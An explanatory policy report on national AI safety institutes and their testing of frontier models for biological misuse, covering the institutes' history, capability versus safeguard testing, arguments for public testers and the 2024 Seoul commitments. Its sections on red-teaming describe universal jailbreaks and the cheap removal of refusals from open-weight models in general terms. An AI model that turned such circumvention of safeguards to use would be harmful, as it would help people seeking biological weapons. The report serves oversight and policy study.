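# National AI safety institutes and biological misuse: mandates, testing and independence from industry

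## What the institutes are and what they test for

An AI safety institute, or AI security institute, is a public body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. The first ones opened in November 2023, and about a dozen governments now run one or have an office that does similar work. They concentrate on frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. They examine, for example, whether these models could help with cyberattacks or escape human control. Biological misuse, the deliberate use of AI to help make, obtain or release a harmful biological agent, has been one of their concerns from the start.

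The two most prominent institutes are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US center at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. The US center has had three names in three years and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

### Testers without a regulator's powers

Neither body is a regulator. According to AISI's founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute would not declare any system safe or be responsible for release decisions. CAISSI has a similar role. According to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, companies volunteer for pre-deployment testing, in which the center helps evaluate their most capable models before release. AISI's influence therefore depends on whether ministers, security agencies, foreign governments and developers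 act on its findings. In the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, it offers to work with developers as an "independent technical partner". Unlike both institutes, the EU AI Office, which does comparable work within the European Commission, also enforces a law, the EU's AI Act.

A company's own safety team runs many of the same tests, often earlier and with fuller knowledge of the model than AISI's researchers, who do not learn how companies train the leading models. But the safety team works for the firm that wants to sell the model, and outsiders see only what the firm chooses to publish. When the UK government founded AISI, it observed that the top companies ran most evaluations of the top systems themselves, without a common standard, and that nobody outside could verify the results.

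Private evaluators are firms and non-profit groups that build tests for companies and governments. They are not clearly separate from the institutes, which use their work. SecureBio, which builds tests of biological risk, briefed staff of the US center, according to its *2025 in Review*. The contractor Signature Science (2025) announced that the center had selected it to develop benchmarks, or standardised tests, of models' chemical and biological abilities, under an agreement worth at most $3 million. Scale AI, a company that specialises in AI testing, built a chemistry benchmark with the center on a subject that the government chose, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told the outlet that the government itself had to analyse the results and make the policy decisions. Private firms may well write the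 tests, but the institute's distinctive role is to interpret the results on the public's behalf, with help from defence and intelligence agencies that a private firm cannot call on in the same way.

### From a taskforce to a network

The British institute began as the AI Foundation Model Taskforce. According to Markson's *New AI Safety Institute seeks to ‘prevent surprise from unexpected advances’*, the government created the taskforce in April 2023 to build the first team inside a G7 government that could evaluate the risks of frontier models. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair in June, and in September it became the Frontier AI Taskforce. A New York Times profile of AISI, which The Indian Express carried in 2026, traces the institute to a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak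 recalled that the pace of development had surprised even them.

Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, told Parliament about the change from taskforce to institute, which Sunak had announced on 26 October (Donelan, 2023, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*). The institute launched on 2 November, at the close of an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* presented it as a way to put the taskforce on a permanent footing. The institute took over safety research and evaluations, while the search for uses of AI in public services stayed with the science and technology department (Markson, 2023, *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*). Its founding paper gave it the mission of minimising surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid advances in AI.

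The United States founded its own AI Safety Institute the same month. President Biden's executive order on AI led to its creation, and NIST housed it, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. In April 2024 the two institutes signed an agreement to test models jointly, and the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists two joint pre-deployment evaluations from the end of that year, one of an Anthropic model and one of an OpenAI model.

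Other countries followed. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, governments declared that they intended to cooperate, and that November ten members launched a network in San Francisco. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as technical organisations and included both institutes and "government mandated offices". This explains how Australia could be a founding member even though it did not open its own institute until 2026. The other members were Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. China and India have formed similar institutes but were not among the ten.

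### What the new names meant

Both founding institutes have since dropped the word "safety" from their names. Peter Kyle, by then the UK technology secretary, announced the British institute's change to "security" on 14 February 2025. Kyle (2025) told a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or commit fraud. AISI would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. This narrowed its remit, although Kyle said in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute's work "won't change". The founding paper had put biased outputs and discrimination among the early priorities for testing. It had also named help with biological and chemical science as something to test,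 and that part of the remit was not reduced.

The United States announced its change in sharper terms. On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competitiveness. MacKenzie thought the core mission continued under a new name, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible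 Innovation.

The center's task list partly supports each reading. Assessing rival countries' AI systems and defending American technology against "burdensome" foreign regulation fit Carvao's reading. The center must also evaluate capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks", including biosecurity.

The current name, CAISSI, comes from an executive order that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. The order, published as the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The stated reason is that today's systems far exceed what people imagined when the older term appeared. The order's text, reprinted in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, defines the new term to cover the same technologies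 as the old one. "Super intelligence" in a federal document therefore does not mean a machine that surpasses human beings, as it long has among researchers. The task list in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* is almost the same as the June 2025 list, with "SI" in place of "AI", and still includes biosecurity.

Bodies connected to the institutes have also dropped "Safety" from their names. In December 2025 the international network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported that NIST removed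 "Safety" from the name of its consortium of outside organisations in May 2026, but assigned one of the consortium's six working groups to chemical and biological security.

### From intention to release

A biological attacker needs more than information. Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at RAND, an American policy research organisation, describes a long pathway. A person or group must first want to cause harm, then obtain materials, design, build and test an agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. Guerra sees technical, operational and motivational barriers throughout.

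A general-purpose model can help most directly where the obstacle is knowledge. It can gather scattered published science, explain it to someone without the training to read it, and suggest why a piece of work has failed. Guerra also asks whether a model might strengthen a person's motive, which tests of scientific knowledge do not measure. Later in the pathway, the obstacles are increasingly physical. A model cannot supply materials or a laboratory, and companies that make synthetic DNA can screen their orders. Written advice is an imperfect substitute for practical skill gained by repetition. Producing and releasing an agent would also require equipment and organisation, and would risk detection.

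Which help matters therefore depends on who receives it. A lone novice lacks nearly everything on the list, and good answers to questions supply only part of it. A trained group with a laboratory may lack one piece of expertise, so a single good answer could help them more. A state with a weapons programme may need no model or may have its own, and Guerra doubts that safeguards on commercial models would slow it down. She adds that researchers find it very hard to test the whole pathway, so they test parts of it. A high score on one part is not enough to establish how likely an attack is.

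The kind of AI also matters. Chat models answer questions in ordinary language. Agents are built on such models but can also use software and carry out a series of actions with little supervision. Biological AI tools are models trained on biological data, for example to predict or design proteins or genomes. They are relevant to the design stage, and users generally need scientific training to interpret the output. CAISSI's chemistry and biology team evaluates this kind of prediction and design and also works on security. The categories are starting to overlap, since an agent can operate a biological tool for someone who could not do so themselves. In October 2026 AISI published a study of whether coding agents can rebuild such tools from limited published information. If they can, controlling access to the original tool offers less protection.

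### Two questions about the same model

For any of these systems, an institute tests what the model could do for a malicious user without safeguards, and how well the safeguards prevent it. The UK's founding paper set out separate groups of evaluations for "dual-use" capabilities, which can serve good or bad ends, and for the security of the system.

Capability testing measures what a model could do if it did not refuse. Refusals get in the way, because a model that declines every request would score zero however much it could have explained. Testers want to measure uplift, which is how much better people do a task with the model than with the resources they would otherwise have, such as the internet. FedScoop explains uplift more loosely, as assistance beyond what the user already knows, and by that measure an ordinary search engine provides uplift too. AISI's research agenda, in its plans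 for work on cyberattacks and crime, compares people who use AI with people who have only the internet. The institute withholds the details of its biology and chemistry work from the agenda.

A safeguard is a measure that stops or limits misuse, such as refusals trained into the model, filters on inputs and outputs, account monitoring, or checks on who the users are. Institutes test safeguards by red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers and look for a jailbreak, an input that makes the model give answers its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak works across many harmful requests, so an attacker doesn't need a new one for each question. Determined testers usually succeed eventually, so the useful result is often how much time and effort they needed.

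Many developers have set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous capability at which they say stronger measures are required. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul Commitments) of May 2024, companies promised to define limits of this kind. A developer whose model reaches such a level may then present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in a stated use. The developer needs capability tests to show how much risk the safeguards must address, and safeguard tests to show whether they are adequate.

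Capability tests and safeguard tests can lead to different conclusions about risk, as two hypothetical models show. A company runs model A on its own servers. Without safeguards, A would give a novice the help of an experienced scientist, but a specialist team needs five weeks to find a universal jailbreak, and the company can fix the flaw once it learns of it. Model B is open-weight, meaning that its developer has published its parameters so that anyone can run and modify it. B offers little more help than a good textbook, but a hobbyist can remove its refusals in an afternoon, and the developer cannot recall the copies. A capability test alone would identify A as the more dangerous model, while a safeguard test alone would identify B. The risk from A is that someone will break the safeguards on a very powerful model or steal it. B permanently gives everybody a little help, and the worry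 is what its successor will be able to do.

Real open-weight models can be closer to the frontier than B is. Guerra's team evaluated several and found their capabilities quite comparable to those of frontier models and their safeguards cheap and easy to remove. Such a model combines much of A's ability with B's lack of protection. An institute that tested only cooperating companies' models would miss it. Kyle told AISI in 2025 to test models wherever they come from, open or closed. The American center has assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026.

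## Why a government might test for biological misuse itself

Companies already test their own models for biological misuse, and private evaluators such as SecureBio can check the results. Supporters of a public institute therefore have to show both that someone outside the company should do the testing and that it should be the government. Several of the usual arguments establish only the first point.

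### The company's incentives

The most basic argument is that almost everyone killed in a large outbreak would have no connection to the company whose model had helped to cause it. Economists call such harm to outsiders an externality. In RAND's August biosecurity strategy (RAND, 2026), Guerra's team planned for events at least ten times the scale of COVID-19, which killed a confirmed 7 million people. The company could not compensate the survivors of such an event, because a court can collect no more than the company owns. A company that weighs only its own losses will therefore spend less on prevention than the public would want.

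Competition adds to the problem. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic admits that safety work can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities". The policy also allows for "marginal risk analysis", the argument that a model adds little danger because rival models already pose much of the same danger. Every company could make this argument truthfully while the industry's total risk stayed high. If a decision to go ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, Anthropic requires approval from both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, but this rule does not bind its competitors.

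The main reply is that a government can correct an externality without testing anything, by making companies liable for harm or ordering them to pay for tests that somebody else runs. The Belfer Center's *Deterrence by Resilience* (2026), a Harvard report led by Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall, formerly President Biden's homeland security adviser, combines both approaches. It recommends mandatory biosecurity evaluations before release, along with tax credits and protection from liability for organisations that use independent audits and other safeguards. Liability alone looks weak, since investigators might never trace an attack to a particular model. Mandatory testing doesn't depend on tracing attacks, and some companies accept it. In its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), Anthropic asks governments to require catastrophic-risk tests and the use of external evaluators. These requirements would also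 bind competitors that now test less.

A second argument is that a company has a stake in the results when it evaluates its own model. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The company's stake can matter even if they are honest, because a biological evaluation involves many judgement calls, such as how many experts to consult and how much effort to put into getting the model's best performance.

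*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) examines several of these choices ("CB" stands for chemical and biological). Anthropic had concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare expertise a well-resourced team would need to make a novel weapon. The outside reviewers, who worked only from published evidence, noted that the expert trials behind this conclusion may have involved fewer than ten people, and that only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. They also estimated that the human participants in one automated task had two to ten times the model's resources, so the model's score may understate its ability. Defining the threshold is also a judgement call. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic had narrowed its threshold for novel biological weapons to one route, the replacement of scarce human experts.

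Yet the outside reviewers agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of the threshold. Companies also publish embarrassing facts about themselves. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the company itself disclosed the lapse. A company's stake in a result is a good reason to check it, but does not show that the result is wrong. Any evaluator without the same stake could do the checking, and a government courting AI investment may have a stake of its own.

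### What a government can add

Governments have knowledge and legal permissions that make it easier to argue for a public tester in particular. Intelligence agencies may know which groups are seeking biological weapons and what is holding them back. A tester with that information can focus on the AI help that would matter most to a real attacker. Government laboratories may also lawfully work with hazardous material that an AI company or a small non-profit could not keep. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington research organisation CSIS, recommends that the US center lead tests of advanced biological AI tools, supported by a taskforce drawn from several federal agencies.

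The government's advantage is smaller than it appears. Edward You, a former FBI agent, helped develop the 2010 federal guidance on screening orders for synthetic DNA. He recalls in *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) that officials needed to know what people were ordering and with what intent, but did much less about intent. AI companies hold threat information that intelligence agencies may lack, because they can see what their users ask. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks reviewed an Anthropic report on misuse before its release in September 2026. He told The New York Times that it contained "chilling examples" of state-sponsored weapons developers using leading models (*Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*).

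Private contractors can also hold security clearances, and licensed private laboratories can handle some dangerous material. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking results. These are reasons to prefer an institute that exchanges information with companies over one that works alone in secret.

A single tester could also compare companies' models by giving each one the same questions, tools and computing budget. The companies' own reports make such comparisons difficult. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (2025) found that automatically graded question sets made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The companies had published too little about their other evaluations for a reader to tell what a given performance meant, so an official could not use these reports to decide which company's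 model was the most dangerous.

But a private group can also provide a shared test. *SecureBio AI* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026), an account of SecureBio's work in 2025, reports that all the leading American developers have cited the group's tests in release documents or risk frameworks. However, two companies can run the same test under different conditions, as the dispute over the resources given to Mythos 5.1 shows. A private evaluator with equal access to every model could solve this. Relying on a single test also carries risks, whether a government or a private group runs it. If the questions miss an important ability, they miss it for every company, and developers may learn to train for the test.

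The last argument is that ministers need their own knowledge before they legislate or respond to an emergency. In February 2025, RAND and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, brought about 25 experts together in Paris. According to RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures*, the problem behind the meeting was that neither scientists nor policymakers fully understood how capable frontier models were in biology or how much harm they might enable.

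Published knowledge can also go out of date quickly. *How to solve AI biosecurity* says that in December 2024 a team from Stanford, MIT, Princeton and elsewhere reviewed the literature and essentially concluded that current models posed no immediate risk. By April 2025 OpenAI had reversed its earlier assessment, so a government relying on the December review would have had to reconsider within months. Company reports help, but Anthropic publishes its risk reports only every three to six months, and the August 2026 edition described the position on 15 July.

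Officials who depend on companies for information may also not get it. After a series of cyber incidents involving Anthropic's models, members of Congress complained in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar of the company's "unwillingness to provide Members of Congress with the information we requested". Those incidents did not involve biology, but a minister facing a suspected biological attack could have the same trouble getting information, with far less time.

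A law that compelled disclosure would ease that problem, and outside advisers could explain the disclosures. SecureBio's staff have already given a national security briefing and presented to officials who work on export controls. But officials still have to judge whether the advice is good, which is hard if they have never run a test for biological misuse themselves. A small team that designs some tests and repeats a selection of other people's could keep the necessary skill in government without a large public laboratory.

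### What a private reviewer can see

SecureBio's 2026 review of Anthropic's chemical and biological risk reporting is a useful test of how far private scrutiny can go. Anthropic removes some passages from its risk reports before publishing them. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, it gives an external reviewer a version from which it removes only what it must to obey the law or protect its legal rights. The February 2026 report includes a chapter on novel chemical and biological weapons, which covers the abilities of Anthropic's models and the measures against misuse. Anthropic asks the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days and expects to spend some time answering questions.

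The reviewer considers whether the report contains enough information, whether its reasoning is sound, and whether the public version leaves out too much. The reviewer must protect confidential information, including national security information, but may otherwise publish what it likes, including criticism of Anthropic's conduct. Mythos 5.1's outside reviewers cite SecureBio's review to support what they consider the minimum for a major release. An assessor who has all the non-public data behind a company's decision and gets answers to follow-up questions can draw public conclusions about the risk.

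Those conclusions can be unwelcome to the company. METR, a non-profit evaluator best known for measuring how well AI systems work on their own, examined another part of the February report, in which Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* drew on non-public material and found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to change the public text in response. The review did not concern biology, but it shows that a private reviewer with privileged access does not always endorse the company's claims.

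Reviewing a company's report falls well short of testing its model. A reviewer may object that three experts were too few, but these terms give the reviewer no right to recruit twenty more and repeat the trial. A reviewer with only one company's confidential data also cannot compare that company with its rivals. Anthropic lists national security restrictions among the legal reasons for redacting a report, so a private reviewer may never see the information that a public institute is best placed to hold.

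Anthropic also largely controls when a review happens. Its policy requires one only if the report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has passed the company's threshold for automating AI research. A model's biological abilities do not trigger the requirement. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request more reviews, but Mowshowitz noted that it had not requested one for the August 2026 report. The outside reviewers of Mythos 5.1 also complained that Anthropic had disclosed no third-party assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks.

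SecureBio licenses its tests to several frontier companies and has supplied some of them with data for making models safer. It also has a multi-year philanthropic grant and government work in the United States and the EU. Anthropic says reviewers should not be teams whose revenue and success depend "entirely" on it and similar companies. A group with SecureBio's mixed income can satisfy that rule and still have a financial interest in keeping those companies as customers.

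A second paper from the Belfer Center suggests a way to strengthen private evaluators without replacing them. The government would define the safety outcomes it wants and license private auditors to enforce biosecurity safeguards at frontier companies, using technical standards from NIST or the US center. A licensed auditor with legal powers could demand access that SecureBio now receives by invitation. However, if companies choose and pay their auditors, a lenient auditor will win more business. The government would need enough skill to notice lenient audits, which is a reason for officials to do some testing themselves.

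### Whether model tests deserve the money

Some critics doubt that the risk justifies this effort. In *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, the pseudonymous blogger cremieux accuses Anthropic of fear-mongering and of making strong public claims about biological risk while showing little public evidence of competence in biology. cremieux fears that the result will be "onerous government overreach". Overreach would do harm, because the knowledge that worries biosecurity officials is also useful for finding cures. Moreover, until recently, most examples of biological misuse came from research settings.

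Others think the sceptics underestimate the danger. The Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) cites controlled trials in which AI improved the work of people with modest scientific backgrounds. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) challenge the common, reassuring belief that weapons work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people cannot learn from written instructions.

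This disagreement is partly about facts that good tests could help to settle. If the sceptics are right, they should want a tester that does not sell models or benefit from alarming claims about them. A public institute does not sell models, but it may benefit from alarming claims if its budget depends on ministers continuing to believe in the danger. Publishing reassuring results as readily as alarming ones would be some evidence against that bias.

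Public testing may also give companies a seal of approval. Brent and McKelvey warn that flawed safety assessments may create a false sense of security, and a government's name could strengthen that effect. AISI partly addresses this by refusing to declare systems safe, but a company can still advertise that the government tested its model. The danger would grow if audits earned companies protection from liability, as some proposals suggest, because a clean result could then save them money in court. Private audits have the same problem, but they don't put the government's reputation at stake in the same way.

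Spending on later defences is appealing partly because a firm that sells synthetic DNA can stop a suspicious order whichever model the customer used, including an open-weight model that no institute has tested. Disease surveillance can also catch natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents. *Deterrence by Resilience* recommends mandatory DNA screening and a national monitoring system as well as model evaluations. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (2026) similarly combines measures inside AI systems, such as removing dangerous information and filtering inputs and outputs, with checks before DNA synthesis and better surveillance.

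RAND's strategy places nine defences along the path to an attack because, Guerra says, no single measure is "bulletproof". An attacker might get past any one of them, but each makes an attack somewhat harder and adds another chance of detection. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports the resulting judgement that the risk is potentially catastrophic but manageable if government, scientists, the public health sector and technology companies develop suitable safeguards.

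Guerra is concerned that AI could make biological weapons easier to acquire, help people bypass biosecurity controls, or make it possible to design agents that do not exist in nature. Tests can show how close a model is to doing each of these, and whether the company's safeguards hold. The concern about bypassing controls is especially relevant to the choice between testing and DNA screening, because a screening system that worked against unaided customers may need changes once customers have AI help. But testing adds protection only if a company or government changes something in response to the results.

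The remaining objection is that governments cannot hire the people they need. The outside reviewers of Mythos 5.1 put the pay of Anthropic's research scientists in machine learning and biology at roughly $150 to $250 an hour, which few civil service pay scales would match. Skilled staff can also leave. Guerra, who helped build the US government's ability to evaluate models, now works at RAND. But her time at the US center, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists notes spanned both the Biden and Trump administrations, is evidence that government can attract such people. CSIS argues that NIST and the center need proper funding because this expertise is fragile, and warns that proposed budget cuts threaten it. If talent is scarce, it makes sense for an institute to buy much of its testing from groups such as SecureBio, but government should still have people who can judge that work.

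### Which arguments need a public tester

The externality argument justifies making companies pay for prevention and submit to checks. Only a state can impose that duty, but it can let private bodies run the tests. Companies also have a stake in their own results, which is a reason to use an outside evaluator, public or private, as long as the company cannot choose a friendly one or decline the review. Comparing companies requires equal access to each and common test conditions. A licensed private tester could have both if the law required every developer to cooperate.

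Secret threat information and the needs of ministers are stronger reasons for having a public tester in particular. Contractors can help with classified work, but officials control the information and have to decide how a finding bears on a real threat. Ministers can buy tests and advice, but they still need staff who understand both, especially in an emergency. These two arguments justify a skilled team inside government with direct access to models, but not a public monopoly on testing. They would be weak arguments for an institute that could see only what companies chose to show it.

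## What governments and companies promised at Seoul in 2024

What a public tester can see depends partly on what companies have promised to show it. Many companies made their promises at the AI Seoul Summit, which South Korea and the UK hosted on 21 and 22 May 2024, six months after the Bletchley Park summit. The summit produced three texts from governments and one from companies. Only one of the four, a statement by ministers, mentions biological weapons, and no company signed it.

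### The three government texts

Leaders of ten countries and the European Union met by video on the first day and agreed the Seoul Declaration. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. In the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), they affirm a "common dedication" to cooperation on AI. They also support efforts to create or expand AI safety institutes and say they want to build networks among these institutes. No signatory promises to found an institute, and the Declaration does not mention outside testing of models. The leaders only "note" the promises that companies made the same day.

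The same eleven signatories attached an annex, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which is more useful to an institute because it describes what cooperation could involve. Governments might share information about models' capabilities and risks, monitor safety incidents, and exchange evaluations or build them together. But the list begins with "may include", and several items are qualified by "where appropriate". The signatories also state a "shared ambition" to develop an international network for advancing the science of AI safety.

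Ministers from a larger group agreed the Seoul Ministerial Statement on 22 May. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), which reprints all three texts, lists 27 countries and the EU as signatories to the statement. They included India, Kenya, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which had not signed the Declaration.

The passage on weapons is in this third text, where the ministers recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons, or the means of delivering them. This is close to uplift, but the ministers gave no baseline for comparison and did not say how much help counts as meaningful. They left state weapons programmes out of the definition and referred instead to existing law, including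 the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention. They suggested measuring dangerous capabilities "without appropriate mitigations", which is how institutes now test capability.

The ministers recognised their "increasing role in promoting credible external evaluations" of frontier models developed in their own jurisdictions. That helps the American center more than AISI, since OpenAI and Anthropic are American. Through their institutes "or other relevant institutions", the ministers also planned to share best practices and, "as appropriate", evaluation datasets, and to work together on guidelines for safety testing. They planned to identify the thresholds at which risks become severe, and aimed to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France.

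All three documents are statements of political intent, so a government that did nothing afterwards would break no law and face no penalty. China still didn't sign. Its representatives attended in person and joined the discussions on the second day, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI regulation, notes that China had signed at Bletchley and would sign again at the next summit, in Paris.

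### What the companies agreed to

One Chinese company, Zhipu.ai, signed the companies' text, the Seoul Commitments. The other original signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and xAI. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic and two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.ai, joined in February 2025, which brought the total to 20.

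The companies undertook to publish a "safety framework focused on severe risks" before the French summit. They did not specify which risks are severe, so a company could publish a framework that omitted biology. The closest they came to a commitment on biology is in the second of the eight clauses, which covers thresholds. These thresholds should align with international agreements to which a company's home government is party, according to the copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in AGORA, an archive of AI governance documents. For most governments, those agreements would include the treaty banning biological weapons, but that treaty forbids states to make the weapons and gives little guidance on how much a chatbot may explain.

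In Clause I, companies promise to assess the risks of their frontier models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They should consider what a model can do, where they will deploy it and how well its safeguards work. They should also consider, "as appropriate", results from outside the company, such as those from independent evaluators and home governments. The clause does not commit companies to giving safety institutes, or anyone else, the access needed to produce those results.

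The wording is weaker still for AISI. The companies define a home government as that of the country where a company has its headquarters, which for OpenAI and Anthropic is the United States. AISI could qualify only as an independent evaluator or as one of the "other bodies" that the home government considers appropriate. The opening paragraph of the Commitments lists external red-teaming among the best practices that companies will adopt, but a company can satisfy that by hiring a contractor. The institutes therefore have to negotiate access with each company. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report from late April, before the summit, that three of four developers had yet to give AISI the pre-release access agreed at Bletchley.

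Under clause II, companies set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". They must explain how they chose the thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable situations. A note adds that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", perhaps the most useful sentence in the text for an outside tester. Under clause III, companies promise to explain how they will use safeguards and security to keep risks below the thresholds, for example by changing how a model behaves or by protecting its unreleased weights, the parameters a thief would need to run it.

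Clause IV contains the strongest promise. Companies commit to set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold, and to continue developing and deploying it only if they judge that the remaining risk would stay below that threshold. "In the extreme", they commit not to develop or deploy a model if safeguards cannot keep the risk below the threshold. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* includes this promise in its opening summary. The clause covers development as well as release, which matters because a company may use a powerful model internally, or have it stolen, before releasing it.

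Companies also promise to keep investing in better assessments and safeguards (clause V) and to assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources to keep the earlier promises (clause VI).

Clause VII requires public transparency, except where information would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. Biological tests fall under this exception more readily than most, because a detailed account of what a model got right could help an attacker. Companies should still share the withheld detail with "trusted actors", including their home governments or a body those governments appoint. This is the commitments' best basis for involving an institute, although it is also qualified by "as appropriate". Under clause VIII, companies explain "how, if at all" governments and other outsiders take part in assessing their risks. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul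 Summit*, a forum post from the time of the summit, points out that a company can meet this clause by explaining that no outsiders are involved.

### What an institute could check

Some of these promises are much easier to verify than others. The table lists what an institute would need to verify each clause if a company cooperated.

| Clause | Could an institute check it? | Evidence it would need |
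|---|---|---|
| I. Assess risks before deployment | Yes | Dated test records, the exact model version, and the chance to repeat some tests |
| II. Set thresholds and monitor them | Only if the threshold is precise | The definition of the threshold, and results from a version of the model that does not refuse |
| III. Explain and apply safeguards | Yes | The safeguards as customers will meet them, and time to attack them |
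| IV. Stop if risk stays above a threshold | Partly | Assessments of the remaining risk, records of the decision, and dates of training and release |
| V. Keep investing in safety | Barely | Staffing and spending over several years |
| VI. Assign roles and resources | Partly | Internal rules and interviews with the people responsible |
| VII. Be transparent, and tell trusted actors more | Yes | The confidential report, to compare with the public one |
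| VIII. Explain outsiders' involvement | Yes | The company's published explanation |

Checking compliance with clauses VII and VIII requires no laboratory or specialist test, and a good journalist could check clause VIII. Checking clauses I to III requires the technical skill that AISI and the US center at NIST have built up. The forum post gives an early example of how such testing can go wrong, in which Google shared a Gemini model with AISI before deployment, but only with its safety training and filters in place. Testers can use such a model to measure how well the safeguards hold, but its refusals make it a poor guide to whether the model has reached the capability thresholds in clause II.

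Of the important clauses, Clause IV is the hardest for an institute to verify. An institute can find that a model has crossed a capability threshold and that its safeguards fail, but it cannot easily establish that no better safeguard was available, or why executives went ahead. That would require internal records, which the Commitments give institutes no right to see. The Commitments also don't specify what should happen if an institute and a company disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold.

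Supporters of the Commitments recognised that the promises were limited. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said that governments would "obviously" have to add regulation. Dan Hendrycks, then safety adviser to xAI, thought the promises helped lay a foundation for national laws. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, expected the Commitments to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough.

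### Who published a framework

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted frameworks of this kind when the Seoul text was written. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* now lists 12 signatories with a published framework: those three, Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia and xAI. IBM has only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung has published a framework for AI that runs on devices. METR lists six others as having published nothing: 01.ai, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.

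The number of signatories that have kept the promise appears to have stalled at 12. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also counted eight that had not, including all three Chinese signatories. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine leading companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026, still found no framework from Mistral or Zhipu (now Z.ai). The institute campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, so it has a strong interest in the outcome, but anyone can easily check whether a framework exists.

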